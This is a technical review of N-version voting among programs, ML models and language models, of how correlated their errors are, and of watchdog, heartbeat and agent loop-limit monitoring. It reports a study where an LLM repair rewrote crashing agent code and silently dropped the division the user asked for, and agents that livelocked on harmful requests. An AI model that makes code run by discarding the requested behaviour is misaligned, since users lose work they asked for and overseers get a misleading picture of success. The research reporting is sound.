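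Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does not hurt on average if no input has a difficulty above 0.5. If some inputs are above 0.5, adding versions may help at first and then hurt. In one of their hypothetical cases, seven versions were better than five or nine.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, with no difficulty above 0.1 and an average version that fails with a probability of 0.0002. Five voting versions reduced the probability of failure by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula gave a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under the independence formula. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so the size of the shortfall depends on distributions they chose as plausible.

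### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treat all teams as drawing from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input then has one difficulty under method A and another under method B, and the formula becomes

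P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. If those inputs tend to be easy under the other method, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs involve awkward geometry, another 1% involve awkward timing, and the rest are easy. Programs written with method A fail on half of the geometry inputs and none of the timing inputs, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs. An A program and a B program never fail together, but two A programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs.

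The separation has to be almost complete, though. Suppose instead that each method fails on 40% of the inputs it handles badly and on 10% of those the other handles badly. Each program still fails on 0.5% of inputs. An A program and a B program fail together on 0.08%, about half as often as two A programs, but 32 times as often as under independence. The covariance is positive again because neither method fails on the other 98% of inputs.

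Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They concluded, more modestly, that different methods should do better in a two-channel protection system than one method of the same average quality. This does not carry over to 2-of-3 voting, where three methods do worse than one in some constructed cases. It also fails if one method is so much less reliable than the other that two programs made with the better method would be more reliable than one of each.

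Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether running different software on redundant computers is worth the effort. Airbus did so on the A320, A330 and A340, although the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use different types of processor in their redundant computers.

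### Three versions or one good one?

Extra versions can be worth having even if they do not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed on 698 inputs in a million, and an average 2-of-3 system failed on 37, which is 19 times better. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives these figures in reply to Hatton's 1997 argument that three ordinary versions are a better buy than one state-of-the-art version. If the programs had failed independently, the average 2-of-3 system would have failed on only about one input in a million.

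The average partly reflects one bad program, which accounted for about half of all the failures. Without it, the ratio drops from 19 to 11. A buyer of a single version might have got that program, so part of the benefit of voting was protection against getting a bad version. That protection was incomplete, since some 2-of-3 systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions improved. To test this, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time. The ratio first fell to 7, then rose unevenly and reached 92 with 15 programs removed, broadly as Hatton had predicted.

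They found the opposite trend in data from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991). That experiment tested 20 versions on about 900,000 inputs each in six environments with simulated sensor failures. In the two environments where an average version failed most often, on 2.9% and 0.6% of inputs, voting reduced failures by factors of 12 and 64. In the other four, where an average version failed on less than 0.05% of inputs, voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2 to 5.

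Neither experiment was about this question, as Littlewood and colleagues admit. Moving a program to an easier environment is also not the same as improving it. The evidence is enough to reject Hatton's claim as a general rule, but not to establish the opposite rule. A project cannot know in advance which trend its versions will follow.

The money for extra versions could also go into testing and improving a single one. Armoush cites an estimate that each additional version costs 75–80% as much as a single version, so three versions cost about two and a half times as much as one. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha compared the two options in 2001 under a fixed budget and almost always preferred the single version, even assuming uncorrelated faults.

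The main argument for adding a second version is that improving a single version gets steadily more expensive. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a 1985 experiment that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a second version in a recovery block masked about 70% of the primary version's failures. Improving the primary by the same amount might have cost more than the second version did. The second version did not need all the functions of the first, and in some systems a much simpler checker can take its place.

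Language models have now made additional versions much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. This weakens the objection about cost, but it does not make the versions' failures more independent.

Reliability is hardest to show by testing when a system must almost never fail. For civil aircraft, the usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system averages at least 100,000 hours between failures, testers must run it for about 460,000 hours without a failure. At the same ratio, testing to the aircraft target would take more than 500,000 years.

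Engineers can test each version to a modest level and multiply the failure probabilities only if the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom. Littlewood and colleagues likewise conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system, which is infeasible for the most demanding targets.

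## Does voting still work when the versions are trained models or AI-written programs?

Voting still helps in both cases, since a vote usually does better than the average version. But it helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, and it often does no better than the best single version. The two cases need separate treatment because trained models always make some mistakes, while ordinary programs written by AI run without any AI, and some may be entirely correct.

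### How different can trained models be?

In N-version machine learning, several trained models process the same input and a voter combines their outputs. Designers can make the models differ by varying the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers), training each model on different data, or connecting each to a different sensor, such as a radar or a second camera. They can also use a single model and give it several altered copies of one image, hoping it will not misread all of them.

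Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far some of these differences reduce the correlation between errors. For two models that each fail with a small probability p, they derive

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Suppose p, each model's probability of failure, is one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both models fail once in 100 million inputs. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to about once in a million. At 0.5, both fail once in 20,000 inputs, so the second model only halves the probability of failure.

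The experiments used pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, but also made the networks less accurate.

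The two architectures differed by only one layer, which is a weak test of architectural diversity. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared methods that differ more. On photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of models built from decision trees. Li and colleagues trained their models on only 2,000 images and did not try to make them accurate, so the weak correlation may not hold for models accurate enough to use.

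Gottschalk and colleagues also trained two networks with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's joint accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different views of the object kept the correlation between their errors low without any such penalty. Five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the correlation averaged about 0.24. The networks were also less accurate, each getting between 70% and 82% of digits right. At least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, the same as the best single network. If their failures had been independent, this would have been 90%. Adding up the probabilities that the networks assigned to each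 digit worked better, getting 89% right.

The correlation also depended on confidence. On the eighth of the images where the networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly. On the eighth where they were least confident, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. Some of the confident errors may come from mislabelled test images, where even a correct answer would be marked wrong. If they are real errors, neither the networks' agreement nor their confidence would reveal them.

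Correlation between the systems' errors affects testing as well as reliability. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Using two independent systems would reduce that to about 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the number is about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller test takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion about conventional software.

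### Voting on boxes instead of labels

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car", so a voter first has to match the boxes that refer to the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) groups boxes that have the same label and enough overlap, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.5.

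The voter then applies one of three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector found, the consensus rule keeps those that at least half found, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all found. Requiring more detectors to agree removes more false alarms but also misses more real objects, so the affirmative rule misses the fewest objects and the unanimous rule removes the most false alarms.

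Nagao and Machida propose two measures that do not depend on the rule. Cov_OD is the average share of objects that at least one detector got right, and Cer_OD is the average share that all got right. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is then 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. Older versions of these measures score whole images, so both would be zero here because neither detector got everything right. False alarms also count as objects, and a detector gets one right by not reporting it.

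The test used 2,000 scenes from a driving simulator. As the number of detectors rose from one to five, Cov_OD rose from 0.806 to 0.956 and Cer_OD fell from 0.806 to 0.628. Giving one detector the images from five cameras had a smaller effect, with a Cov_OD of 0.903 and a Cer_OD of 0.687.

Cov_OD is an upper limit that a voter could reach only by always choosing the right detector. Nagao and Machida scored the actual votes by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The best single detector scored 0.588. Four detectors under the consensus rule scored 0.609, but adding a fifth, the weakest of the set, lowered the score to 0.559. The rule requires two votes out of four but three out of five, which may explain part of the drop.

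Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 trios from seven detectors. None matched the best single detector under the consensus rule. Adding cameras lowered the score under every rule, even though Cov_OD rose. One reason is that the test scored only objects visible from the central camera, and some of these were displaced or hidden in the other cameras' views.

The measures are still useful for choosing detectors. Combinations of different architectures had higher Cov_OD than combinations from one family, and across the 35 trios Cov_OD correlated with the score under the affirmative rule at 0.72. But a high Cov_OD only means that the right detections are somewhere among the outputs.

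### Weighting votes by risk

Some mistakes in reading traffic signs are much more dangerous than others. A car that reads a 20 km/h limit as 70 may speed up, while one that confuses a school crossing with a cycle crossing will probably behave safely. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) accounted for this difference when combining the networks' votes. They rated every possible confusion between German traffic signs as harmless (0 points), minor (1 point) or severe (10 points). A network's risk score is its average number of points per image, and its voting weight is inversely proportional to that score.

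The three networks were AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, with weights of 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573. In "soft" voting, each network contributes a probability for every sign instead of a single label, and the voter adds up the probabilities. The results cover 6,315 images that Gao and colleagues had not used to set the weights:

| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network (EfficientNetB0) | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
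| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft vote, weighted by risk | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The weighted soft vote was the best of these, but the differences are small. When Gao and colleagues split the images differently, it made 14 severe errors, compared with 16 for the best network, and slightly more minor errors. The weights are useful here only with soft voting. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total weight, so the other two networks can't change the result of a weighted vote on labels.

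The advantage was clearer when Gao and colleagues altered the images slightly to mislead the networks. Under the milder setting of their stronger attack, the best network's accuracy dropped to 55%, with 118 severe errors. The weighted soft vote and a plain majority vote both got 62% right, but the soft vote made 48 severe errors while the majority vote made 338, nearly three times as many as the best network. When all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them. A system with a safe state could have treated that disagreement as a warning and switched to the safe state instead.

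### Voting among language-model answers

Language models can also vote. Several models answer the same question, and the system takes the most common answer. Recent tests mostly show that this does no better than asking the best model alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli uses the average correlation between the models' errors to estimate how many independent votes the panel is worth:

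effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind helps little, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be readings that a minority of people preferred.

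*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where the answers are less open to interpretation. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on average the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

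A vote can only return an answer that some model gave, so it must fail whenever every model is wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen proves that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine this rate. A small example with three models and four questions shows why:

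| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models gets one question wrong in common, so the correlations are identical. In case 1, at least one model is right on each question, but the majority is right only on question 4 if the wrong answers match. In case 2, no model is right on question 1, but the majority is right on the other three. Neither the correlation nor the ceiling predicts how well the vote will do, so a designer has to test the vote itself.

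Chen also tried to pick the right model for each question instead of voting. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing perfectly for every question would have scored 96.7%. A trained selector captured about 9% of that difference, but the margin of error included zero. When Chen described each candidate's strengths to a language model and asked it to choose, it picked the overall best model every time.

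Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the models have no publicly known connection. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Several of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, but Chen's included leading models from mid-2026.

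### Programs written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools for writing, running and correcting code. Ron and colleagues gave the specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment to five agent systems, which between them ran 23 models. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

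On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios. The average trio failed on 131 inputs, while the average single program failed on 387. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input.

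In all, 11,844 trios never failed, but most of them are weak evidence for voting. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on their own, and 10,296 of the trios included at least two of these, which the third program cannot outvote. Of all the trios, 7,000 had at most one such program, and voting removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%.

Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and caused 56% of all single-program failures. Without it, the average program failed on 173 inputs. The published totals almost exactly match what would happen if the remaining failures came from 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote would then fail on those inputs whenever a trio contained at least two of the 18. There are 5,406 such trios, and only 5,452 trios ever failed.

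If this explanation is right, the trio average without the worst program would be about 136, and voting would reduce failures by about a fifth rather than two-thirds. Voting protects well against one bad version but poorly against a mistake that more than a third of the versions share.

Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, though none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

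Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits two other conditions, which involve angles, because the specification does not define whether a program should measure the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but every program had to use a comparison function that allows a small tolerance, and near the limit the methods give different answers. The circle mistake looks more like poor geometry, similar to the gaps in the students' mathematics in 1986.

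### A test on 224 problems

One specification with one dominant mistake is weak evidence about programming in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote programs in five languages and under three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The study excluded the largest frontier models. It also excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for earlier models, so that the failures would be informative.

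Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. They counted a program or a vote as successful only if it passed every test for the problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five.

They then divided this gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced, which gave 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. For five programs, the rounded figures imply that independent failures would have given a reliability of about 0.95.

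| Source of the versions | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. The best combination by this measure, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But no mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

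Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs, so voting is weakest where programs most need it. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so part of the overlap probably reflects differences in difficulty within the groups, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had tried to use overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, to judge whether areas of the grid were connected, without looking at the layout. So even programs that rarely fail the same tests can share a fault that other inputs would expose.

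### Do the two studies disagree?

Both studies found that failures coincide far more often than chance would produce and that a vote beats an average program. Their conclusions sound opposed because they emphasise different comparisons. Ron and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the average program, and call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Nogueira and colleagues emphasise the shortfall against independence and against the best model, and conclude that current models are not independent enough for N-version programming.

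Neither study found a vote that beat the best single version. In the experiment with coding agents, no vote could have done so, because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures. Voting is more useful when the best version is unknown. The 200 acceptance tests did not identify it, since all 48 programs passed them, including the one that later failed 10,469 times. But a project that can easily generate 48 programs can also compare them on a million inputs and investigate every disagreement before choosing one. This would have exposed the circle mistake, because many of the programs handled the circles correctly.

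The studies give different impressions of how much mixing sources helps. In the experiment with coding agents, 65% of pairs of failing programs from the same agent system (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems (87 of 158). This difference is modest and comes from a single problem. The evidence from 224 problems is the better guide, and it favours varying the model over varying the language or prompt.

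An ambiguous specification can mislead every version, but versions can also fail together without one. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because their specifications are precise, and the programs still failed together. Common training data is a plausible cause, since language models learn from much of the same public code and text. Neither study tested this directly. The closest evidence is from the small vision networks, whose errors became less correlated when they were trained on separate images.

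Both studies count a vote as failed whenever most of the versions fail, even if their wrong outputs differ, so the count may overstate the danger for some contest problems. This does not apply to the circle mistake, because each condition in that specification has a yes-or-no result, so the wrong programs agree.

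## How does a system notice that a component has stopped or stalled?

Voting compares outputs, so it only works on components that still produce them. A component that has crashed or hung produces nothing, and the rest of the system can detect this only by measuring time. It has to set a deadline for the component to signal that it is still running, and react when the signal is late.

*Detection Techniques for Fault Tolerance* (Hanmer, 2004) counts a silent stop among the better ways for a component to fail, because a stopped component cannot corrupt other components. A component that keeps running incorrectly is worse, because the others may assume it is working correctly. The simplest timing patterns detect only components that have gone silent, while stronger ones also detect some that are running incorrectly.

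### From timeouts to watchdogs

With a timeout, a caller sends a request and stops waiting after a fixed time. This protects the caller, but it reveals little about the other component if many requests need no reply. The acknowledgement pattern requires a reply to every request, so a missing reply points to a failure. This adds little overhead because it mostly uses messages that the components already exchange. However, it detects failures only when requests are being sent, so a crash at midnight may go undetected until the first request in the morning.

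A heartbeat covers these idle periods, because the component sends it whether or not it has work to do. If engineers cannot change the component, the monitor can instead regularly send it requests and check for replies. Both methods need spare network capacity, and a lost message looks the same as a crash.

A hardware watchdog is a countdown timer that the program must keep restarting, which engineers call "feeding" or "kicking" it. It needs no network. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), part of a set of software standards for cars, warns that a watchdog running on the processor's own clock can miss a hang. Some systems therefore add a second watchdog outside the chip. Pont and Ong found that some microcontrollers switch off the built-in watchdog whenever the processor idles between tasks.

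A simple watchdog resets the processor only if the program's signal comes too late, so it misses a program stuck in a loop that keeps sending the signal. A windowed watchdog can catch a short loop of this kind because it also resets the processor if the signal comes too early. For example, it might accept a signal only between 40 and 60 milliseconds after the previous one.

A question-and-answer watchdog is even harder to satisfy by accident. It sends a random value, and the program must reply in time with the right answer, which depends on both that value and the results of the program's internal checks. Armoush describes a similar "keyed" watchdog and advises generating the keys while the program runs rather than storing them in memory.

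### Why a timer should not feed the watchdog

This protection depends on which part of the program feeds the watchdog. Koopman (2010), in *top two mistakes with watchdog timers*, describes a watchdog that resets the processor after 250 milliseconds. A programmer sets a hardware timer to interrupt the processor every 200 milliseconds and run a short routine that feeds the watchdog.

A timer interrupt occurs whatever the main program is doing. If the interrupt routine feeds the watchdog, it keeps doing so even when the main program hangs, and the watchdog never resets the system. The feeding shows only that the timer and the interrupt still work. Koopman considers this worse in some ways than having no watchdog, because people believe they have protection. The main program loop should do the feeding instead.

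Many controllers run several tasks that take turns on one processor, and one can fail while the others continue. Koopman (2014) therefore requires the program to check every task before it feeds the watchdog. Beningo, a consultant on embedded software, suggests that each critical task set a flag when it runs. A separate task then feeds the watchdog only if all the flags are set.

Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* reports that the throttle software of the 2005 Toyota Camry fed its watchdog from a timer interrupt. Such an interrupt can keep running after a task has died. The software also checked for an overloaded processor, but Koopman points out that a dead task lowers the load. Barr and Koopman were experts for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, in which a jury found that defects in the throttle system had caused a death.

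Barr lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped running. The watchdog detected one of these stoppages. A different mechanism intervened in eight others, in four cases only after the driver had moved a pedal. The other 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

Toyota's expert testified that the car's fail-safes would catch any realistic failure, and Barr could not say with certainty which defect caused the crash. But Barr lists the watchdog findings among those that Toyota's expert did not rebut.

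### Checking the path through the program

Car software can also check whether a program does its work at the right rate and in the right order. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024), programmers mark checkpoints in the code, and the program reports each one as it passes. The monitor can then apply three checks:

- The alive check counts how often the program reaches a checkpoint in a given period and compares the count with a minimum and a maximum.
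- The deadline check measures the time between two checkpoints. It reacts if the second comes too early, too late or not at all.
- The logical check tests whether each new checkpoint may follow the previous one.

Suppose a control task runs every 10 milliseconds. It passes checkpoint A when it reads the sensors, B when it calculates and C when it sets the output. The alive check accepts 9 to 11 passes through A in 100 milliseconds. The deadline check allows 2 to 6 milliseconds from A to C, and the logical check allows only the order A, B, C, A. The checks then react to different faults:

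| Fault | Alive check | Deadline check | Logical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task hangs | Detects it | Detects it only between A and C | Misses it, because no new checkpoint arrives |
| The task runs twice as often as it should | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The task takes 8 ms from A to C | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| The task skips the calculation | Misses it | Detects it only if A to C takes under 2 ms | Detects it |
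| The task calculates a wrong number | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If a program has a single checkpoint, the monitor can check only that it runs at the right rate. Checkpoints at every branch let the monitor check far more, but they make its configuration large and complex.

These checks still need a connection to the hardware watchdog. In AUTOSAR's design for conventional controllers, a module called the Watchdog Manager evaluates the checks and regularly sets a counter. A separate driver feeds the hardware watchdog and lowers the counter by one each time. If the manager stops renewing the counter, it reaches zero and the driver stops feeding the watchdog, so the driver can safely run on a timer.

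The counter also delays the reset. For example, if the driver feeds the watchdog every 20 milliseconds and the manager hangs just after setting the counter to 5, the feeding continues for 100 milliseconds. If the hardware then waits another 50 milliseconds, the reset comes 150 milliseconds after the hang.

This design can miss failures. If engineers configure no checks for an operating mode, no check can fail in that mode, and the watchdog continues to be fed. A bug in the manager could also keep renewing the counter, so AUTOSAR suggests putting checkpoints in the manager itself. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, an open-source library with the same three checks, uses only an alive check to supervise the monitor.

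### Choosing a time limit

A time limit has to be longer than the longest gap in normal operation but short enough to prevent harm. Suppose an industrial press can injure someone 200 milliseconds after its controller hangs, and cutting the power and braking takes 120 milliseconds. If the controller hangs just after feeding the watchdog, the full limit passes before the watchdog reacts. The limit can therefore be at most 200 − 120 = 80 milliseconds.

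Suppose the controller feeds the watchdog once per loop, and a loop usually takes 20 milliseconds but can take 35 when many interrupts arrive. The watchdog's time limit must then be between 35 and 80 milliseconds. Beningo suggests starting at two to three times the longest expected task, which here gives 70 to 105 milliseconds, so only the lower end of that range is safe. With a limit of 70 milliseconds and a timing error of up to 10%, the watchdog reacts after 63 to 77 milliseconds, which is still between 35 and 80.

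If an occasional self-test made the loop take 90 milliseconds, no watchdog limit would work. The designer would have to split the test into shorter steps or make the press stop faster. If the watchdog were suspended during the test, a hang in the test would go undetected, and EmbeddedRelated's *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns* lists suspending the watchdog during long operations as a common misuse.

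Not every system needs this precision. A guide hosted by the chip maker NXP suggests a limit of several seconds if the only aim is to keep a system from hanging indefinitely.

The designer of a heartbeat chooses the interval between messages and how many missed messages count as a failure. Hanmer sets the minimum interval at the worst-case round trip plus the processing time at both ends. With a round trip of 30 milliseconds and 5 milliseconds of processing at each end, the minimum is 40 milliseconds. Waiting for three missed messages avoids a false alarm when one gets lost, but it takes about 120 milliseconds, which is too slow for the press. Hanmer recommends a small number of missed messages for critical tasks with no substitute and a larger number for tasks that other components can take over.

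### Separating scattered faults from clusters

A persistent fault needs a response, but a single transient fault may be harmless. Armoush recommends that monitors keep some history to distinguish the two, and AUTOSAR allows a component to fail an alive check without triggering a reaction.

The leaky bucket counter used in telecommunications tracks a component's recent faults with a single number. Suppose a circuit board's counter starts at its maximum of 5, loses one for each fault and regains one each hour, and the system removes the board when the counter reaches zero. Five faults in ten minutes would empty the counter, but one fault a day would never lower it below 4. A system that only counted faults would remove a board with one fault a day after five days, even if the board had recovered every time.

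The refill rate determines how often a board can fail and still stay in service. With these settings, a board that fails every 30 minutes brings its counter to zero in about four hours, but one that fails every 61 minutes can stay in service forever. The designer has to decide what rate of faults the system can tolerate indefinitely.

A reset counter can stop a watchdog from resetting a system again and again. Pont and Ong note that a program can usually find out at start-up whether the watchdog caused the last reset. If the program keeps a count of these resets in permanent memory, it can restart normally after an isolated one. After several resets close together, it could instead shut down or switch to a simpler "limp-home" program, two of the recovery options Pont and Ong describe.

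### Timing checks on software that runs a model

The software that runs a trained model can crash, run out of memory or wait forever for a processor, like any other software. Timeouts, heartbeats and watchdogs detect these failures without modification.

Time limits are harder to choose for language models, because a long answer may take many times as long as a short one. If the server sends the answer in pieces, the caller can limit the time between pieces instead. A model that repeats one phrase endlessly would pass that check, so the answer also needs a maximum length.

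*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) applies these patterns to agents that run code written by a language model. The agents run for long periods, for instance to watch a camera and switch on a lamp. Each agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the system sets a time limit on its processing steps. If an agent crashes, a supervisor restarts only that agent, with its saved data. After repeated crashes, the supervisor waits longer between restarts, up to an hour. If the agent's code keeps raising errors, the system prompts a language model to repair it.

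In a demonstration, the user requested an agent that counted people and divided the count by zero once it reached ten. After the division failed three times in four seconds, the language model rewrote the code, and the count continued without a reset. But the new code omitted the division the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that a repair "restores liveness, not intent". They report one run and no systematic measurements, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

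Wrong answers usually arrive on time, so they are in the last row of the table of checks. To detect them, or a gradual loss of quality in a running service, a monitor has to check the content of the output.

### Limits for agents that loop

An agent built on a language model works in a loop in which the model chooses a tool, a program runs it, and the result goes back to the model. The loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer. If the model never gives one, the agent can continue indefinitely while every call succeeds and every heartbeat arrives. The heartbeat then shows that the process is running but not that the task is advancing, much like a watchdog fed from a timer interrupt.

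A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of rounds, and a budget limit ends it after it has used a fixed amount of money or computation. Both work like a timeout. A no-progress limit is closer to program-flow supervision, because it is triggered by repeated actions or by a task state that has stopped changing. The program that runs the loop should enforce these limits, since a model that fails to detect that it has finished may also fail to detect that it has reached a limit.

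Suppose the longest successful run in testing took 40 steps, each step costs 5 cents, and the user will pay at most $5 per task. The step limit must then be between 40 and 100, and the designer picks 80. If the agent starts repeating itself after step 10, it wastes 70 steps, or $3.50, before the limit stops it. A rule that stops the agent after three identical calls in a row would waste at most 15 cents. But an agent that alternates between making a change and undoing it never makes the same call twice in a row, so only the step or cost limit would stop it.

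*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured such loops in seven models. The agents could read files, write files and run Python code, and each run lasted at most ten turns. Yu and colleagues counted three or more identical tool calls in a row as a livelock, a state in which a program stays active but makes no progress.

There were four tasks. One was an ordinary calculation, and the other three were requests that the agent should have refused, such as deleting a patient's record for fun. When the agents went straight from a brief plan to using tools, the results were:

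| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemma (two tasks) | 14 | 5 |
| Malicious request | 7 | 3 |
| Ordinary calculation | 7 | 1 |

Of the 28 runs, 9 contained a livelock. GPT-4o looped in all three of the tasks it should have refused, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B never looped. The loop in the ordinary task came from Llama-3.1. In the run Yu and colleagues describe for this task, the agent found the correct average early, then kept rereading the file and recalculating the same result until it reached the turn limit.

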